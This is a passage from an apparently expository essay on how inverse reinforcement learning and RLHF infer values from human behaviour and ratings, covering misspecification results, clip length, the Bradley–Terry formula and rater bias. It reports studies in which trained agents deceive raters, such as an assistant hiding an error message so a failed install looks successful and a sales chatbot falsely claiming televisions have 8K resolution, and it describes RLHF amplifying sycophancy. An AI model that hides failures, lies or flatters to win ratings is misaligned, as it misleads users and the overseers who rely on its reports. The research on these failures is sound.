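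A second version allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people mark down everything that is not immediate very steeply at first. Suppose that Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, and that finishing is worth 2.2, payable the day after she works. Seen from today,

working today = −1 + 2.2/2 = 0.10

working tomorrow = −1/2 + 2.2/3 ≈ 0.23

So each day she prefers to start tomorrow, until day 9, when she can no longer wait and 0.10 is better than nothing. She values the task more than twice as much as she dislikes the work, yet she behaves exactly as Alice did. The version that allowed for such discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

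The longer a person's plans, the more easily the wrong values can predict her behaviour better than the right ones. Imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers her goal could reach 100%, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal may push it below 99%, and the wrong values then fit her behaviour better. The mistake shows only if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first learner would predict that she ignores it.

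One might object that the details of a student's behaviour would show whether she is studying for an exam or for pleasure, since people study differently for each. Steinhardt and Evans found this reasonable but not reassuring, because a model with a more realistic structure does not always predict better. In language modelling, researchers had expected models with grammatical trees to predict the next word better than models that treat text as a plain sequence, but the sequence models predicted better.

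This part of the objection depends heavily on the kind of data. Long records of one person can show a plan unfolding, but short snapshots of many people are far more common. If one person is studying today and another is relaxing, they may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Pollsters face a similar problem when they question new people each time. A candidate's gain of two points could mean 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Some internet companies do have long records of individuals, but mostly of what they do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes but not the exam or the internship that followed. Having a person's entire policy would remove the worry about short-term data, as Rohin Shah remarked in a preface to the essay, but it would not resolve Christiano's objection.

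### Which wrong assumptions do harm

These examples show that wrong assumptions can mislead IRL, but not how wrong they have to be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exact conditions. In their framework, a person has a true reward R* and turns it into behaviour by some rule g, while the learner assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R_H that satisfies

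f(R_H) = g(R*)

R_H is thus a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour if the assumed rule were correct. If the rule is wrong, the output contains no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also notes that the learner still returns a well-defined reward in this case, but that it may not be the person's own.

Skalse and Abate call an assumption robust to a departure if R_H is always equivalent to R*. The two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter sense matters when training stops short of the best policy. The table gives their results for three common assumptions. *Maximum causal entropy* is a later model related to the path model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers.

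| The learner assumes that people | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| act optimally | None | None, and the ranking stays uncertain even if the assumption is true |
| are Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action is the most frequent and every action has some chance | A wrong noise level only |
| follow maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise level only |

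The theorem behind the middle row is favorable to IRL. If people choose the best action more often than any other, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward whose optimal policies are correct, however people's errors are distributed among the remaining actions. This condition is also necessary. Alice violates it, because she reliably waited even though working on day 1 was best for her.

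A wrong noise level is harmless because behaviour depends only on the product of the reward and the person's consistency, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a similar model of choice. If people are twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, but doubling every reward doesn't change their ranking.

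The discount factor is a different matter. Skalse and Abate proved that if it is wrong by any amount, however small, none of the three assumptions guarantees even the right best policies. Suppose that a commuter can go straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Take any reward for these trips and construct another by adding 99 to the step from home to the café and subtracting 100 from the step from the café to the office. At γ = 0.99, the value of the detour changes by

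99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0

so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. At γ = 0.98 it changes by 99 − 98 = 1, which may be enough to make the detour the better choice. If the learner assumes 0.99 and the commuter really discounts at 0.98, the data give it no reason to prefer one reward to the other. Larger additions produce larger reversals.

Errors about how the world works cause similar problems. Suppose the learner believes that an action has two equally likely outcomes, when the real odds are 60 to 40. Adding 100 to the reward for the more likely outcome and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change the average reward under the learner's belief, but raises it by 20 under the real odds.

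The 2023 theorems classify two rewards only as equivalent or not, so they cannot distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between rewards from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. It shows that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance typical of two unrelated rewards.

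These are worst-case results, so one contrived pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. The commuter example needs a bonus of 99 that a penalty of 100 almost cancels, and Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards would count against rewards that large. The follow-up acknowledges that excluding such pairs might restore some guarantees, as long as this doesn't also exclude the true reward. Evidence about more ordinary cases is milder. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments with biases from psychology found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that if a reward near the true one explains an expert's behaviour, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does. The results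 on discounting apply only to decisions with consequences spread over several steps, because a one-step choice has nothing to discount.

### The objections as testable claims

Stated with the conditions under which they apply, the objections are:

1. Accurate prediction of people's choices does not separate their mistakes from their values. This matters wherever a system should do better than the people it learns from, however much behaviour it observes.
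2. Any behaviour fits any reward under some account of how people choose, so every learned reward depends partly on an assumption that behavioural data cannot confirm.
3. If a learner is wrong about the options people had, it mistakes their constraints for preferences.
4. If it is wrong about what they knew or noticed, it mistakes ignorance for preference. People who are still discovering what they like pose a related problem.
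5. Short records hide long-term goals, especially when they are snapshots of many different people.
6. Random errors are fairly harmless even if the learner misjudges their size, but a bias that regularly leads people to the worse option can produce a wrong reward.
7. When consequences unfold over several steps, even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the environment removes the general guarantee that the learned reward favours the right behaviour.

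## Short clips and single responses: what the rater gets to see

Steinhardt and Evans warned that short records of people's behaviour hide their long-term goals from a machine that watches them. In RLHF the roles are reversed, and people watch the machine, usually only briefly. The length of what they watch was originally chosen to get the most out of a rater's time.

### Clips of a second or two

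In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per pair. A robot task needed 700 comparisons and an Atari game 5,500, so the human work took between half an hour and five hours per task. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

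They also tested clip length. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and matching the results would have taken far more comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. Raters took a while to work out what was going on in very short clips, while for longer clips judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team aimed for the shortest length at which judging time was still roughly proportional, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds for Atari. This choice depends on how fast a person can take in a scene and does not account for how long an agent's actions go on having effects.

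The clips may have been too short in Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a stack of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. When a program compared clips by the points scored in them, the agent eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. So the clips seem to have contained enough information, and people had trouble extracting it, though the human result comes from a single training run.

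The instructions also told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its performance as average.

The agent looked much further ahead. The reward model scored each moment, and the reinforcement learning algorithm added up those scores over the game, with a discount factor of 0.99. This discount gives an ε-horizon, as Abbeel and Ng define it, of about 687 steps, or 46 seconds of play. If the reward model learns from the clips that being shot is bad, the algorithm can learn which manoeuvres lead to being shot. This division of labour is reasonable as long as good play is a sum of moments that each look good or bad on their own.

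Christiano and colleagues also removed all variable-length episodes so that the agent would learn only from people. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over or the player dies, and the agent can learn something about the task from that timing even if it never sees a reward. They replaced the robots' early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn, and hid the ends of Atari games from the agent.

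### One response, one episode

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In some tasks, GPT-2 continued a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens for another 24 tokens in a given style, such as cheerful. In others, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts in up to 75 tokens. Raters picked the best of four outputs. Each prompt and its output formed a complete episode, and training used two million episodes with a discount factor of 1.

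*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) describes single-turn RLHF as a decision process with a horizon of one step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem a *contextual bandit*. "Bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where a gambler's choice of machine has no effect on the next pull. "Contextual" means that the learner sees some information before it chooses, here the prompt. The prompt may contain a long earlier conversation, but the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the user does after reading the response.

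*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats every token as a decision. This gives hundreds of steps but still no later consequences, because no user, tool or other outside party acts between tokens.

The bandit formulation avoids Skalse and Abate's objection about wrong discount factors. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons of single steps carry no information about how people weigh the future. A developer who later uses the same reward over many steps must therefore choose a discount factor without evidence from the data. Knox and colleagues count the work on InstructGPT and ChatGPT among the cases with one-step segments.

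A one-step episode is a fair description of summarization, since the rater can read the whole summary. It fits conversation less well. Shani and colleagues give the example of a user whose question lacks a necessary detail. The chatbot can answer directly, which is usually the right thing to do, but asking for the detail may lead to a much better answer two turns later. A rater choosing between the two replies sees neither the user's response nor what the chatbot would do with it.

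### Two clips with the same sum

Knox and colleagues worked out what a cut leaves out when a clip stops in the middle of a task. In the formula from 2017, the chance that a rater prefers a clip depends on its *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how far the choices in the clip fell short of the best available ones. Write V*(s) for the total reward that perfect play would collect from state s onwards. If chance plays no part,

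regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Suppose that a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, six steps away. At the start, V* is −6. In clip A the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it takes two steps away from it:

regret of A = −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0

regret of B = −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4

Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the summing model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. The regret model applies the same logistic formula to the difference of 4 and predicts that 98% will choose A. The summing model can even predict that raters will prefer the worse clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The summing model favours the first car because only the second has lost any points.

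To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where a delivery earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. After dropping people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 on such data. The summing model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57, so they typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. The gap is modest, but people favoured clips that ended in better positions even when the difference in sums was held constant.

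With fewer than a hundred preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summing model. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected part of the data purely to help the summing model, and without that data it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good play, but a novice watching two seconds of chess cannot. The way people judge can also be changed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get raters to judge in the way a chosen formula assumes, and the 2017 instruction to consider only events in the clip pushed raters towards judging by summed reward. If raters still judge by regret, the learned numbers describe how good each choice was, but the algorithm wrongly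 uses them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses this error.

Comparing sums over clips of equal length also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. If the van gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, every two-step clip is worth 2 instead of −2. Both sides of each comparison rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the best policy is now to drive around forever and never deliver anything. This problem had dramatic effects in Knox and colleagues' own experiments. They suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to the same length. Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for doing so, but fixed-length episodes would have protected them from this error too.

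None of this affects a single response if nothing that matters happens after it. Regret and partial return predict the same choices when two clips start from the same state and both run to the end of the episode, with no element of chance. Two answers to the same prompt then meet these conditions. The constant is also harmless, because every response takes exactly one step. It would matter again if a developer added up a learned score over the turns of a conversation, because a positive constant would reward the chatbot for keeping the conversation going.

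### Raters who miss part of what happened

Even a complete response can fail to show the rater everything. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. One explanation they offered is that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The problem is worse when a model uses tools, because much of its work is then hidden from the rater.

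*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only part of what happened. It assumes that she forms a belief about the rest and then chooses by the usual formula, using the reward she expects given that belief. RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it learns how good each episode looks to her. In the paper's example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the second installation fails. The first installation is worth 1 point and the error subtracts 5, so a log that shows both gets −4. If the assistant adds a command that suppresses error messages, the rater sees one successful installation and may score it at 1. The second installation still fails, but with a gap of 5 points the formula predicts that she will prefer the version with the hidden error about 99% of the time.

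Their main theorem says what must go wrong whenever a policy that looks best is not really the best. By definition, averaged over episodes,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

When RLHF favours a policy over a truly optimal one, the favoured policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. With more overestimation, the policy gains by making the rater think too well of it, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. (The definition doesn't require intent.) With less underestimation, the policy loses true value in demonstrating its worth to the rater, which they call *overjustification*. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss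 what to do next.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that comparisons are unlimited. It doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. Lang and colleagues also tried to repair RLHF by giving the learner an exact description of the rater's beliefs. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The repaired version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In some cases, feedback from a rater who can't tell two outcomes apart cannot determine how much each is worth, even if the learner knows exactly what the rater believes. This is the IRL critics' objection about ignorance, applied to the rater instead of the person whose behaviour the learner observes.

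The objection about short records has changed in a similar way. A learner that watched Alice put off her paper for eight days had to guess whether she cared about it. A rater comparing two pieces of advice for Alice can take into account that Alice wants to finish. The rater can apply her long-term goals directly, so she doesn't need to show them in her behaviour. But she has to predict where each piece of advice would lead, and the advice itself may influence her prediction.

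### Showing raters what happens next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage mistaken forecasts can do. Its chatbots advised simulated customers who could learn about products only by asking the chatbot. A customer's true utility was −1 for a purchase that failed their requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the preferences. When this model rated each conversation as soon as the conversation ended, training raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to tell a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, although neither did.

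In Liang and colleagues' alternative, the customer first decides, a simulation shows what came of the decision, and only then does the evaluator give a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so false claims no longer pay. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
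|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

In the first row the two chatbots are practically tied. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Other researchers let the conversation continue before anyone judges it. Shani and colleagues trained a model to teach a topic to a simulated student, using a language model's preferences between whole conversations. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the result was preferred to that of single-turn RLHF 82% of the time, but with a smaller model only 55%. The same language model supplied the training preferences and judged these comparisons, so the figures measure how well training met its stated goal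 of producing conversations that this judge prefers. In a further comparison, the single-turn method used a judge that saw how the conversation would continue after each candidate reply before choosing between them. Training on whole conversations still won 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such forecasts go out of date as training changes how the model would continue.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by simulating up to three further turns with a language model playing the user. The score combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. On a document-editing task, looking ahead produced better documents with less text and more interaction than scoring the reply alone, and two turns balanced the benefit well against the computation required. In a study with 201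 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. These figures compare the trained model with the same model before this training, so they can't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

The trained model also asked for clarification more often, sometimes unnecessarily. On a separate test, it did so in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

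In all three projects, language models replaced people during training. The projects also looked ahead only a few more turns, or to the result of one purchase, which is a short time compared with the plans that worried Steinhardt and Evans. A simulation of a student's next year would have to correctly predict the same things that a rater finds hard to foresee.

### Tasks of a hundred steps

Agents that write software or search the web have made long episodes routine. *TRACE* (2026) describes runs of tens or hundreds of tool calls, after which the agent learns only whether its final answer was right. A failed run may contain many good steps, and training on the outcome alone penalises them along with the mistake. *TRACE* estimates how likely a fixed language model is to give the correct answer before and after each tool call, and rewards the call for the improvement. This reward captures the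 difference between where a step begins and where it ends, which a partial return leaves out, but it requires a known answer.

Long runs also complicate how training data is divided and weighted. In an example from *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), one run succeeds after 14 turns and another fails after 50. If the training software stores each turn as a separate row, the failure counts more than three times as much as the success. *KLong* (2026) lengthens the time limit in stages, then cuts runs that exceed the model's memory into overlapping pieces, which a judge model scores against a rubric. This brings back short clips, this time because the model can read only a limited amount at once.

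Evidence suggests that training on entire runs teaches something that judgments of single steps would miss. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an untrained model assigned a trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but was still very unlikely to produce the whole successful sequence, because small differences in probability compound over many steps.

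Most of this progress has not depended on human raters, because training on checkable outcomes needs no human comparisons, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) points out. This removes the problem of the rater's short view for goals that a program can check, but someone still has to judge everything else a user might want from a long task.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) again relies on people for that judgment, but doesn't ask them to rate anything. It uses records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant, and treats each engineer's reply as an implicit evaluation of the assistant's previous turn. A language model turns these replies into labels for every round and also labels whether the whole task was completed. The engineers have a stake in the result and have often tried the code before they reply. But they can react only to what they have noticed by then, so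 the session contains no sign of a design flaw that surfaces months later.

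## The choice formula as a model of human rationality

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a rater's choices into scores, regardless of how much the rater sees. The formula is therefore a theory of human error, the part of IRL that Christiano considered the main problem. It has the same form as the model Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers.

### From all paths to two

In the taxi model, a path ζ with total reward r(ζ) has probability e^r(ζ) / Z, where Z is the sum over all paths. Now consider only the occasions when the driver takes one of two particular paths, A or B. The chance that it was A is

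P(A, given A or B) = (e^r(A) / Z) / (e^r(A) / Z + e^r(B) / Z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Z cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also easier to compute because a comparison has only two terms. According to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all to compute Z.

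*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for the exponential form. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, the exponential form is the choice pattern with the highest entropy.

A demonstration narrows down the reward more than a comparison does, but Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the demonstrator's other options can make the inferred reward wrong. In RLHF, the rater is shown both options, so the learner knows what the rater chose between. This avoids the critics' objection that a learner may mistake people's constraints for their preferences.

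The shared form doesn't show that RLHF took the formula from IRL. Bradley and Terry published their method for ranking items from paired comparisons in 1952, almost half a century before the first IRL algorithms. Christiano and colleagues cited that work in 2017, along with a choice rule that the psychologists Luce and Shepard developed in the 1950s. They compared the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

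### What the formula assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a single true value. When comparing two responses, each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on zero, which is the same for every pair of responses.

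Giving each response a single value rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also means that how often raters choose A over B and B over C determines how often they choose A over C. If the first two rates are both 73%, the gap in value is 1 for each pair, so the gap between A and C is 2 and raters must choose A over C 88% of the time.

Under the formula, errors also become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, raters would pick the worse response less than once in 20,000 comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some support for the general pattern. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68% of the time, and their consistency was low where they had first called a response only "slightly better". Ordinary random error could produce the 68% figure, because a rater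 with an 80% chance of choosing her usual favourite each time would agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Standard RLHF uses the same curve for every pair of responses, which assumes that all questions are equally hard to judge. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. His more general formula divides the score gap by a measure of how hard the responses are to evaluate, which standard RLHF sets to 1. With a gap of 2, raters would choose the better response 88% of the time at difficulty 1 but only 62% at difficulty 4. Standard RLHF would interpret the 62% as a gap of 0.5 instead of 2.

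Skalse and Abate showed that assuming the wrong noise level is harmless in IRL because it only rescales the reward. Their result applies when the same wrong level is assumed throughout. If difficulty varies between prompts, the scores for each prompt shrink by a different factor. The responses to any one prompt keep their order, but the KL penalty more easily outweighs the shrunken scores on hard prompts, so training changes the model less there.

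The last assumption is that the curve is centred on zero. Individual raters may be biased, but their biases must not favour any kind of response on average.

### A 10% chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues did not accept that errors fade to nothing. They thought that raters have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is far better than the other. Their algorithm therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of the random answers favour each side, which gives

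P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) + 0.05

This probability can never exceed 95%. If raters choose A 95% of the time, the corrected formula allows A to be better by any amount, however large. The plain formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The choice formula treats raters' lapses as evidence that the worse response has some merit. Suppose that one response gives a safe dose of a medicine and another gives a fatal one, and that raters pick the fatal dose 5% of the time through inattention. The formula would place the two responses' scores less than three times as far apart as those of the replies about the late assignment, which had a gap of 1.

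The correction also limits the damage from one careless answer. Suppose the reward model scores A 10 points above B, and a rater picks B. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10, and training pushes the two scores together at nearly full strength. With the correction, the loss is 3.0 and the push is less than a thousandth as strong.

Later methods for training language models left the correction out. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used the plain exponential formula for choices among four texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for pairs, as did the InstructGPT team in 2022. Paul Christiano was an author of both the 2019 and 2020 papers, so both teams knew about the correction. Zhou, Fazel and Du's *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) still presents the plain formula as the standard.

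The omission probably makes little difference for most comparisons. At a gap of 1, the correction lowers the predicted probability only from 73% to 71%, and Ziegler and colleagues reported that pairs of similar outputs played a large part in their training. Researchers also don't usually observe a 95% rate for a particular pair. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset compares each response only once, whereas a public contest between 130 language models gave each model over 26,000 matches. A reward model therefore has to combine information from similar pairs. The plain formula is most misleading when one response is obviously far worse than the other.

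### Biases that look like value

Random answers pull scores together but leave the better response ahead. A bias that raters share can put the worse response ahead.

Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one endorses a mistaken belief the user has expressed, and raters on average treat this endorsement as worth 0.5 points. They choose the agreeable answer 62% of the time. The formula has no separate term for a shared bias, so the reward model learns that the agreeable answer is better by 0.5. It then predicts exactly how often the raters choose each answer, so more data from the same raters would not reveal a problem.

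Training can turn this modest preference into a near certainty. If the starting model gives each answer a 50% chance and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty favours the agreeable answer by a factor of e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, and produces it 99.3% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that, in general and to a first approximation, agreement increases if the responses that endorse the user's belief have a higher average learned reward than the others. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

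Several studies have found biases of this kind in human choices. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that responses matching a user's views are more likely to be preferred. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive responses were.

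The effect of length is often small in the preference data and larger after training. In one set of human preferences, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were on average only about 3 words longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over imitation training. After they controlled for length, raters still preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, a drop of about 5 points, so most of the improvement did not come from length.

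Some biases of reward models do not come from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on responses altered to strengthen one feature at a time, and compared the results with human choices. The models favoured agreement with the user about as much as people did, so they may have learned this from raters. They favoured jargon and vague statements far more than people did. A better model of human error would not fix the bias towards jargon and vagueness, because people didn't make that error.

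Hiring more raters or discarding those who disagree with the rest doesn't remove a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which checks based on agreement will not catch. Treating the bias as extra noise helps only in some cases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated raters who gave too little weight to the later part of a trajectory. Fitting the noise level to these raters substantially improved the inferred reward when their short-sightedness fell within a certain range. Outside that range, even the study's oracle method could not recover the reward well.

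Developers can instead correct for a particular bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. But somebody must first decide that agreement is a bias, and the comparisons can't settle this. For example, the right length for a summary depends on how much coverage the reader wants, as Stiennon and colleagues observe. A preference for longer summaries may therefore be a mistake or a sensible wish for detail. Both explanations predict the same choices, which is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. Corrections can therefore remove real preferences along with bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which raters wanted the longer response. The paper also argues that correcting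 one bias can shift the pressure of training to others, because reward models rely on several correlated features.

### Preferences that run in circles

No set of scores can represent a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Zhou and colleagues consider transitivity plausible for individuals but at odds with evidence about populations. Individuals may have cycles too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

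*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the score with a general preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that beat the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against any other policy. In the example, it produces each of the three responses a third of the time. Against A, it ties when it also produces A, wins a third of the time when it produces B, and wins two thirds of the time when it produces C, for an average of exactly 50%.

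Early algorithms often guaranteed convergence to the equilibrium only for an average of all the policies from the training run, which would require storing many copies of a large language model. Zhou and colleagues developed a method whose final policy approaches the equilibrium. The multi-turn training by Shani and colleagues, which compared whole conversations, belongs to the same family of methods. Yet Raheja and Pochhi show in their survey that standard RLHF, DPO and several DPO variants still use the Bradley–Terry model.

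Dropping the score removes the assumptions about transitivity and the shape of the error curve, but it still assumes that people's choices reflect what they value. If 62% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, that answer wins the game as well. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) adds that these methods consider only the average win rate, so a response that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The paper proposes objectives that give more weight to bad outcomes.

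### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend RLHF against much of this criticism. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, not predict how often people choose each one, because any transformation of the rewards that preserves the order also preserves the best response. On this view, the Bradley–Terry formula is one convenient way to learn the order. They also propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without using the other response as input. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and found the classifier to be a workable alternative.

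The argument is strongest when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Training under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. With β = 1, the polite reply about the late assignment ended up with a 73% chance because it was 1 point ahead. A lead of 3 points would have raised that to 95% without changing which reply ranked first.

Biased raters are a more serious problem. The defence assumes that a rater's chance of choosing the truly better response depends only on the size of the true gap and never falls below 50%. If the candid answer is really better by 0.3 points, the raters who add 0.5 points for agreement will see the agreeable answer as better by 0.2. They will then choose the candid answer only 45% of the time, and more data from them would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. If the candid answer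 were better by 1 point, they would still usually choose it, but less often than unbiased raters would.

The ordering defence therefore holds for errors in the shape of the formula, including the missing 10% term, but fails when a shared bias is larger than the true difference in quality. Skalse and Abate found nearly the same limit in IRL, where the Boltzmann assumption is robust to almost any pattern of errors as long as people choose the best action more often than any other.

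The formal guarantee also requires the reward model to match more than 85% of the raters' choices, a condition that real data may not meet. If people asked twice repeat only 68% of their own choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and their errors on the two occasions are independent, no model can match more than 80% on average. That study tested its models only on pairs where the rater had called one response "much better", which makes the choices more consistent but leaves out close comparisons. As another remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts. These responses tend to differ more in quality, so raters should make fewer mistakes.

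### Training people to fit the formula

If people do not choose as the formula assumes, a developer can also try to change how they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments with a delivery game in which volunteers knew the rewards. The researchers wanted some volunteers to judge clips by partial return and others by regret. Displaying the relevant number beside each clip moved people's choices significantly towards the intended model, but a developer would need to know the reward already to compute that number.

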